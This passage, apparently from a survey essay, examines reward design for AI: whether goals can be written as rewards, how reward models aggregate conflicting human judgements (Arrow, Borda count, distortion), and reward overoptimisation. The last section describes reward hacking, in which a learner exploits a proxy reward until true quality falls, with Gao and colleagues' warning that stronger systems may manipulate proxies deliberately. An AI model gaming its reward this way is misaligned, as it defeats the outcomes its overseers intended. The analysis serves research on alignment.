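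All these arrangements depend on people being able to object and be heard. Leibo and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems become powerful enough to manipulate or ignore that feedback. They propose spreading the feedback across many independent bodies and designing it to grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they report no test of whether this can be done.

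## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Whether a council chooses a goal by vote or a single designer sets one that nobody disputes, they still have to turn it into numbers that a learner can add up. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, implies that they always can. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. A scalar is a single number, and an expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

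*The Reward Hypothesis is False* (Skalse and Abate) claims to disprove the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis is true of, without affirming or rejecting it overall. The mathematics of the two papers is compatible. They differ mainly over which preferences should count as goals and whether a reward may depend on the past.

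### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is everything the learner observes and does. They prove that a reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

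| Condition | What it requires | An everyday violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. | A woman cannot rank accounting against skydiving, and doesn't think them equal either. |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. | A commuter prefers the bus to the tram because it is cheaper, the tram to the train because it stops nearer home, and the train to the bus because it is faster. |
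| Independence | Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative is the same in both cases. | A player prefers a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £40, but a 20 per cent chance of £40 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | A parent refuses any risk to a child's life, however small, for the sake of a quicker journey. |
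| Temporal indifference | Putting the same experience before two different futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. | A diner who likes curry better than pizza wants pizza for dinner after a curry lunch. |

The player violates independence because the second pair of bets is the first pair with a three-in-four chance of winning nothing added to each. The diner violates the last condition because lunch reverses the ranking of the two dinners, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

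The first four conditions guarantee that some number *u*, called utility, ranks every gamble by its average. A designer could then pay the learner, after each step, however much that step had raised the utility of the history so far. Such a reward might need a complete record of the past. The fifth condition removes that need. If *t* is the present experience and *h* is everything that follows it, then

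*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *r* is the reward, which depends only on the present experience, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof language Lean.

The theorem is encouraging for goals that people recognise but cannot state, because the person doesn't have to supply a formula. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that asks someone to rank the possible experiences, each taken once and twice in a row, and to match each one with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose this puts one day of a bus service at 10 and two days at 19. The equation gives 19 = 10 + γ × 10, so γ is 0.9. A perfectly consistent judge could produce a reward function this way without defining a good service. But real judges are less consistent, and the algorithm has to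 cover every combination of observation and action, which would be impossible for a whole city.

### A task that no state-based reward can express

In most reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the learner's action and its current state, meaning its description of its situation. One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks defined this way, in some environments, no such reward makes exactly those policies the best. An example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the learner may pick the direction.

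Their smallest example has two states and requires a different action in each. The proof is just as short when the actions have to match. Suppose a learner runs a school bus. In the morning it collects the children at the church (*a*) or the library (*b*), and in the afternoon it drops them off at one of those two places. Afternoon follows morning whatever the learner does. The parents don't mind which place it uses, as long as it uses the same one both times.

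Let *m* be the reward for the morning choice and *e* the reward for the afternoon choice. The four possible totals are:

*V*(*aa*) = *m*(*a*) + *e*(*a*)

*V*(*bb*) = *m*(*b*) + *e*(*b*)

*V*(*ab*) = *m*(*a*) + *e*(*b*)

*V*(*ba*) = *m*(*b*) + *e*(*a*)

The first two totals contain the same four rewards as the last two, so

*V*(*aa*) + *V*(*bb*) = *V*(*ab*) + *V*(*ba*)

If both matching policies beat both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. For example, if a designer gives 1 point for each use of the church, church-and-church gets 2 points and each mismatched policy gets 1, but library-and-library gets 0. Discounting the afternoon reward doesn't change this result, because it rescales *e* in all four lines.

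Such failures also occur outside specially chosen puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. For a given finite environment, their algorithm can quickly find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

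Alice could also give up some of what she wants and reward only the church. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a state-based reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. In the bus example, this rules out using the library when the church is shut. They add that a learner seldom finds the best policy in complex problems, so a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

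### Giving the reward a memory

The school-bus problem disappears if the afternoon state includes the morning's stop. The designer can then give 1 point for dropping the children where the bus collected them, so both matching policies score 1 and both mismatched ones score 0. The parents' preferences had violated the fifth condition because the morning's choice reversed which afternoon stop was better. They no longer violate it because afternoons that follow different morning stops are now different states.

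Many kinds of caution also need extra information in the state before they can be written as a reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference by applying a curve, such as a square root, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no state-based reward can reproduce such a curve across all environments. But a designer can add the running total to the state and give its square root as the reward at the end. The reliable option is then worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, or about 1.66.

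When a person discounts some goals faster than others, a reward that combines those goals consistently must also depend on the past. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, models a procrastinator who values play at 0.5 a day and work at 0.3. Each day's delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth.

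| Plan | Value as seen today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The procrastinator therefore plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But the choice is the same tomorrow, so the procrastinator plays again and ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that, under some standard assumptions, no state-based reward can consistently combine aims that discount the future at different rates. The remedy is to store one extra number for each aim, its current weight. After a day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. A second day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the procrastinator works on the second day.

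This makes the plan consistent by applying the first day's preferences to every later day. Pitis thinks that is hard to defend when other generations make the later decisions, and proposes letting the old weights fade. How fast they should fade depends on what people owe to their earlier plans, which can't be determined from the extra numbers.

Adding memory also increases the number of states. Thirty successive choices between two actions produce more than a billion possible histories, too many for a learner to treat each one as a separate state. Adding memory is practical when a short summary of the history is enough, such as this morning's stop, a running total or one weight for each aim.

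### Several rewards at once

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to *Reward is Enough*, by Silver and colleagues, that a capable learner should receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues agree, but object that weighting rules out some good compromises.

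Suppose a planner scores bus plans for speed and for reach. Plan P scores 10 and 0, plan Q scores 0 and 10, and plan R scores 4 and 4. With a weight of *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on reach, P is worth 10*w*, Q is worth 10 − 10*w*, and R is always worth 4. Either P or Q is worth at least 5 whatever *w* is, so R never has the highest total. A planner who judges each plan by its lower score would choose R.

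Defenders of the single number can rightly reply that the planner can wait until the plan is complete and then give a reward equal to the lower of its two scores. P and Q would get 0 points, and R would get 4. This reward is still one number, and it takes account of both objectives without a weighted sum. It only requires a memory of both scores.

The answer fails if the planner applies the rule to averages over chance. A coin toss between P and Q averages 5 for speed and 5 for reach, so a planner who judges by the weaker average will prefer the toss to P, Q and R. No reward, with or without a memory, can rank the toss above both P and Q, because the toss's expected reward always lies between the rewards of P and Q.

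Having many aims therefore does not by itself prevent them from being written as one reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that for animals, a fixed function can combine hunger, thirst and other drives into one number, and the state can record which drive matters most at the moment. According to the paper, the difficulty comes from drives that set a minimum standard, where an option counts only if it is good enough on average.

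Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument for keeping objectives separate, which holds even where a single number could express the goal. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each objective can change its behaviour almost immediately when people change the weights, whereas one trained only on the combined number must relearn. It can also report which objective it sacrificed and for which other. If it detects a trade-off it has not encountered before, as when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, it can hand the decision to a person if there is time.

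### Goals that a memory cannot repair

A budget can set a minimum standard of this kind. Suppose a council wants to carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its expected spending within budget. A generous plan carries 100 passengers but goes £10 over budget, a balanced plan carries 60 and costs exactly the budget, and a cheap plan carries 40 and saves £10. The council prefers the balanced plan to the generous one, which breaks the budget. But if a coin toss decides between the generous plan and the cheap one, the council meets its budget on average and carries an average of 70 passengers. A coin toss between the balanced plan and the cheap one carries an average of only 50, so the council's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages violate independence, and also continuity.

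They conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. A council that budgets this way could fairly reply that the notion is too narrow. The same question arises about the player in the table who took the certain £30. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from the often irrational way the person pursues them, so the player's choices might be a mistake. But if the player understands the arithmetic and stands by both choices, no reward can represent what the player wants.

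Goals that violate only continuity are easier to handle. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer who thinks one outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify any added chance of it. The paper shows that two numbers can represent this goal. The learner first compares the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and considers ordinary reward only to break ties. Under a standard assumption about discounting, one fixed policy is still best from every starting point, as with an ordinary reward. By contrast, a learner that must keep within limits on averages may need to randomise.

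Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single number may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, if policies that differ in their chance of causing a bad outcome always differ by at least one in a thousand, and their total ordinary rewards never differ by more than 100 points, then a penalty above 100,000 points for the bad outcome always puts safety first. In an unknown environment, the difference in risk could be smaller, so no finite penalty is certain to be large enough. They also concede that such strict priorities may be uncommon. A bus company that put safety strictly first would not run its buses if driving added any risk, and a parent who takes a child across a busy road to save a minute is not putting safety strictly first.

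Knowing the environment also helps with goals about what a learner could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring a learner to always be *able* to return to where it started. If the designer knows the map, an ordinary reward can penalise every place with no way back. No single state-based reward does this on every map, because a place with a way back on one map may have none on another. This limitation is largely an engineering problem, and Skalse and Abate point to special algorithms that already handle some goals of this kind.

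Incomparable options pose a different problem, because there may be no missing fact for an engineer to supply. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) asks how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A designer who writes a reward has to decide how much each is worth relative to the other. Giving them equal numbers would not leave the question open, as the choice between accounting and skydiving showed. A person who later reads the reward cannot tell whether the designer weighed the options or entered a number only because the program required one.

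*Three Dogmas* recommends knowing what rewards leave out and staying open to other ways of describing a goal, but not giving up rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) develops this idea by treating reward as one of several languages for expressing preferences. Others include logical conditions, programs that compute rewards, and newer methods that can aim to keep a total within a range.

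## Can conflicting judgements be combined into one reward?

In theory, a perfectly consistent person can supply a reward just by comparing outcomes. A town is harder, because it can be inconsistent even when everyone in it is consistent. Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size rank three new bus plans:

| Neighbourhood | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | B | C |
| Centre | B | C | A |
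| South | C | A | B |

North and South prefer A to B, North and Centre prefer B to C, and Centre and South prefer C to A, so each plan loses one vote by two to one. As with one person's circular preferences, no set of scores can match all three votes. A reward model trained on these residents' comparisons would give the three plans equal scores, just as it would if the residents had no preference between them.

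### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, with a theorem about this problem in 1951. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what Arrow asked of a method for combining rankings:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
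- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
- Whether A comes above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put C.

With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. One person's preferences then always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Collective decisions are still possible, because most voting rules drop the last condition and let C affect the choice between A and B. Conitzer and colleagues show that the rules do this in different ways, using an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities again form a cycle, since A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

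| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C 25, B 24, A 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places (C), then compare the rest | A beats B |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle (A over B) | B, then C, then A |

Three respectable rules pick three different winners from the same ballots.

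Only some patterns of disagreement produce cycles. Majority votes cannot form a cycle if bus plans run along a scale from concentrated to spread out and each resident likes a plan less the further it is from their own favourite point. The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings. A method that uses strength of feeling falls outside it, but needs a way to compare how strongly different people feel.

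### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train one reward model on many people's comparisons are implicitly using a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, meaning how often each option wins on average against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

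*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. The usual formula converts the difference between two options' scores into a predicted win rate. The scores fit best when each option's predicted win rates have the same total as its actual ones. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the option with the most wins overall must get the highest score.

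Suppose 60 residents rank three plans A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A. Plan A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Adding up the win rates gives

A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so a learner trained on them will choose B.

| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first plan | Reward model's prediction |
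|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, yet each plan's total is right.

Many people would call this a fault. Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the method's known failures. A would win a vote against B alone. Every resident ranks C directly below B, so C could be plan B with older buses. Someone who wanted B to win could make it win by proposing C. The 60 could respond by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's total to 0.8 and put A back in front. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport whenever developers pool their comparisons.

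Supporters of Borda count can reply that nobody ranks B last. Choosing B gives the 60 residents their second choice, whereas choosing A gives the other 40 their third and last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. That may be what a divided town wants, though critics complain that it rewards bland options.

If C is a serious alternative, the fact that 40 residents prefer even C to A is some evidence that they strongly dislike A. But if C is just B with older buses, their ranking shows only that they prefer B to A, and Borda count has given that preference extra weight for no reason. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases.

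The result also depends on two seemingly technical choices. If developers draw plans for comparison at random and C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, A gets the higher score. A also wins if developers replace the residents' answers with the majority's choice in each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues say many developers do. The model then ranks plans by the number of majority votes they win, which is two for A, one for B and none for C.

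Near-copies are common because language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. They report a proof that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, provided preferences change only gradually between similar answers. But somebody has to define how similar two answers are, which may be difficult for two bus plans that differ only in their fares.

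### How often raters disagree

People who rate answers for chatbot training data often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them saw more than a slight difference. Raters disputed 39 per cent of the pairs in the first collection and 24 per cent in the second. Agreement between raters was 0.268 in the first and 0.389 in the second, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

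Other measures of agreement give very different figures. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs, and the paper gives 60 to 75 per cent for comparison. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, found that raters differed in 85.3 per cent of cases, but these raters used a five-point scale, which leaves far more room to differ than a choice between two answers.

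Much of this disagreement has little to do with values. In *Diverging Preferences*, length was a factor in 38 per cent of the disputed pairs in one collection and 44 per cent in the other, and mistakes in the answers were a factor in 14 and 24 per cent. About a fifth of disputes arose because the request was ambiguous, and a chatbot could resolve many of those by asking the user. Ali and colleagues' material on gender came closer to a contested goal. Men rated the same answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

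Standard reward models hide such differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's choice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that scores from reward models and AI judges match human ratings less well where people disagree.

### Testing for unanimity and majority

Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences. All 100 residents preferred B to C, so B got the higher score. But this guarantee assumes that the model can score every option separately, whereas a real reward model calculates each score from the option's features.

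In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested whether the guarantee still holds in the simplest such model, which adds up features with fixed weights. They borrowed two axioms, or minimum standards, from social choice theory. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option must get the higher reward. Second, if the model can express a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking. They proved that the standard training method and a wide family of similar methods can violate both axioms.

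To illustrate their counterexample, suppose bus plans A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 for speed, and 1, 1 and 0 for comfort. Most residents value speed and comfort equally, while a minority only want slower buses, so the two groups rank the plans in opposite orders. The best-fitting reward gives the three plans equally spaced values, which is possible only if it counts speed and ignores comfort. Suppose each plan also has a near-copy, and the near-copy of C scores −0.01 for speed and 0.02 for comfort. The majority prefer this near-copy to C because it gains more comfort than it loses speed, and the minority prefer it because it is slower. The best-fitting reward still depends almost entirely on speed, so it ranks the near-copy below C even though everyone prefers the near-copy.

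A more flexible model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail for curved reward functions of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They note that large groups of human raters are seldom unanimous, so they apply the result to chatbots trained on a few written principles, each of which acts as a voter. Such a chatbot could earn more reward for an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. For the simple weighted model, they restore unanimity in an idealised case by spreading the comparisons evenly over all the ways options can differ, but the majority standard can still fail.

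Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both standards. It fills the ranking from the top, considering options in order of how many majority votes they win. It places an option in the next position only if a weighted reward could rank it there without overruling a unanimous preference.

These proofs show what can go wrong. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often it does, using rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements. On 500 questions at a time, a standard weighted reward reversed 2.24 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent of other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalises the model for each such reversal, reduced these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent. Reversals of unanimous preferences therefore seem to be rare,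 while reversals of other majority preferences are common and largely avoidable. But the test used the statements that the models had trained on, so it provides little evidence about new ones.

### The cost of not knowing how strongly people feel

A majority can also be a poor guide to what benefits people most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to each of the 80 per cent who don't need it and 10 points to each of the others. Its average value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but users' comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one, so the chatbot learns to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages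 from comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and apply the reward-model formula to that person's choices, with the gap between two utilities multiplied by a number, β. A large β means that people nearly always pick the option they like better, even if only by a little. A method's distortion is the worst-case value of

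best average utility available / average utility the method achieves

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or about 2.5 when β = 5.

To see why, suppose there are a hundred bus plans. A fifth of the residents depend on plan A, so they value it at 1 and every other plan at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other plan at 0.1. With β = 5, the first group picks A over another plan 99 per cent of the time, and the second group does so 38 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or almost exactly half, of its comparisons, and so does every other plan. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the other plans, even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. A method that guesses will nearly always choose another plan and get two fifths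 of the average utility that A would have provided.

For large β, standard reward models have a distortion at least about twice the unavoidable minimum, though it grows no faster than β². Developers usually keep a chatbot from moving too far from the model they started with, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that real chatbots lose this much. The analysis takes average utility as the goal, which people who care more about the worst-off would dispute.

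### Choosing by lottery

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without that restriction. It trains a chatbot against versions of itself to give answers that people are likely to prefer to those of any other chatbot. For a fixed list of options, this amounts to an older voting rule, the maximal lottery, which gives each option a chance of winning such that no other option or lottery would beat this lottery on average.

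If one option beats all the others, it wins with certainty. Otherwise, the lottery divides the chance of winning among the options in the cycle. For the three neighbourhoods, each plan would have a one-third chance. For the 23 voters, the chances are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. This avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point.

In the town of 60 and 40, A wins every vote, so the lottery always picks it and the 40 residents get no more than they would under majority rule. Random choice also works better for a chatbot, which can give different users different answers, than for a bus network, which a town can't change every day. Near-copies remain a problem too because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they can shift the lottery's probabilities however similar they are.

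### Learning the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons from raters, some instructed to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones, without giving the model information about which instruction applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

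A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The new model did so on 13.4 per cent when it judged answers by the bottom hundredth of their predicted scores. This cautious scoring accounts for the improvement, because the same model favoured harmful replies on 32.1 per cent of the prompts when it used average scores. With the cautious scoring, it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary requests 66.2 per cent of the time, against 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

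The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, and people don't really dispute how a jailbreak should be answered. When people disagree about a goal, judging each option by its lowest scores nearly gives every small group a veto. The spread of scores may be more useful as a warning that a question needs a human decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a similar model and found it clearly better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

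### Protecting the worst-off group

A designer can also multiply the ratings. When the centre and the edge of town rated bus plans X and Y, the average favoured X and the lower of the two ratings favoured Y. The product also favours Y, by 30 (6 × 5) to 27 (9 × 3). Economists call this product Nash welfare. It falls between the other two methods because it penalises inequality but still counts the higher rating.

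These calculations depend on how strongly each group feels, which ordinary comparisons don't show. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent or bitterly divided. The researchers report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about the different types of people to pursue any of these goals.

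Developers could ask for ratings directly, but people can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three raters who think an answer deserves 3, 6 and 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that rater wants. Using the median would prevent this, since it stays at 6. But the median also ignores how much the first rater dislikes the answer, and someone trying to protect the worst-off needs that information most.

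### Separate systems

People with conflicting judgements don't always need to share one reward. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might have their own AI systems, and Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a reward model for each group or adapt a shared one to each user. This is an attractive way to settle disputes about the length and style of responses, but not decisions that bind everyone, such as the choice of a bus network.

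Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that a personalised chatbot will narrow what its users hear and reinforce what they already think.

Where a shared system is unavoidable, Conitzer and colleagues would at least make the voting rule explicit. A jury would rank the possible answers, a rule chosen in advance would combine the rankings, and the reward model would be trained on the result. The rules used in Democratic AI and Community Notes are already public, so people can object to them.

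### Experiments with more diverse raters

Ali and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by training seven language models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's verdicts. Five-point ratings reduced it about 22 per cent more than yes-or-no ratings. The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on ratings from different social groups differed by 3.4 to 5 percentage points.

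These results are useful evidence against discarding minority ratings, but they can't show that the models treated disagreement more fairly, because the researchers had chosen lower toxicity as the goal. Majority voting also left about a third as many ratings to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

Recruiting varied raters is not enough if all the answers they see are alike. Someone who is grieving, for example, might want a reply that draws on their faith, but can't choose one if every option is secular. PRISM is a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to train models on it to favour particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, but the standard methods struggled because the answers varied too little (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). In their survey of 15,000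 people in five countries, the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

When the researchers asked a single model for four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. They then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, which others can now use. The method affects what votes can reveal, so it would help any rule for combining them.

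### Who counts, and how much

The list of voters can matter more than the rule. If 30 commuters from the next town join the vote and share the ranking of the 40 residents who prefer B, then B beats A by 70 to 60. Borda count, majority voting and the maximal lottery now all choose B, so the result depends on whether the commuters can vote rather than on which of these rules is used. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could select representative panels of the people affected, as some citizens' assemblies do, and note that others would have to speak for small children and animals. In practice, outsiders often can't tell whose judgements a chatbot learned from. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the makers of major models have almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds since 2022.

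Even with an agreed list, someone has to decide how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's. In the original town, choosing A instead of B pleases 60 people and disappoints 40. If everyone's preference is equally strong, A does more good. If each of the 40 cares more than one and a half times as much as each of the 60, B does. Gölz and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale doesn't settle this, because someone must first decide whether losing a job and losing five minutes a day can both count as 1. Measuring what people would pay for their preferred plan gives more weight to the rich. Giving everyone the same number of points to spend treats a mild preference as equal to a desperate need if neither person cares about anything else on the ballot.

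## Does strong optimisation of a stand-in still produce good results?

Suppose the town has settled whose judgements count and how to combine them, and an engineer has turned the result into a reward. The learner will raise that reward as far as it can. But the reward is still a proxy, built from a few measurements and judgements, for how well residents can get around, which is what they care about. Rewards based on Silver and Sutton's heart rates, the clips in the backflip experiment or the simulated votes in Democratic AI all work only if the outcome people care about keeps improving as the reward rises.

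Overoptimisation occurs when a learner optimises a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. It is a form of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. The idea is older than machine learning. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it for control.

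### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a council surveys residents about many bus plans, and each plan's score is its true quality plus a random error. The plan with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also had a large error in its favour. The more plans the council compares, the larger that error is likely to be.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of this effect when quality and error both follow a bell curve. If both average zero, then

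expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors vary as much as the plans' true quality does, a plan that scores 8 points above average is only about 4 points better than average. The council gets half the improvement it expected, but this kind of random error doesn't make optimisation harmful, because higher-scoring plans are still better on average.

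Quality usually falls only if the errors get worse as the learner moves away from familiar results. Suppose longer answers were better in all the examples that raters saw. A reward model may learn to reward length, and the learner will then write answers far longer than any the raters judged. Gao and colleagues think failures of this type caused most of the decline they measured. They considered their own models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that their results may not hold for systems that can.

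### The curves of 2022 and what followed

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against a small reward model and used the large one to measure true quality.

In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The researchers measured how far this moves the system from its starting policy with a distance, *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. For best-of-n, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. True quality, counted from its starting level, followed the curve

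quality = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly errors offset those gains. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at a distance of 5 and returns to its starting level at a distance of 10.

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

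These values of α and β are illustrative, and nobody could generate enough answers to reach the last two rows. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to results with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. Smaller reward models had a larger β. If β were 0.25, quality would peak at a distance of 2, which takes only about 150 answers to reach.

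Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, described by the formula *d*(α − β log *d*). It moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in finding one for the other.

Some later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

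Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. Suppose people make *M* comparisons, any given answer has a chance *p* of being relevant to a request, and the quality of answers varies with a standard deviation of σ. If the qualities are independent and follow a bell curve, then

average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of *d*² and log(1 + 2*pM*))

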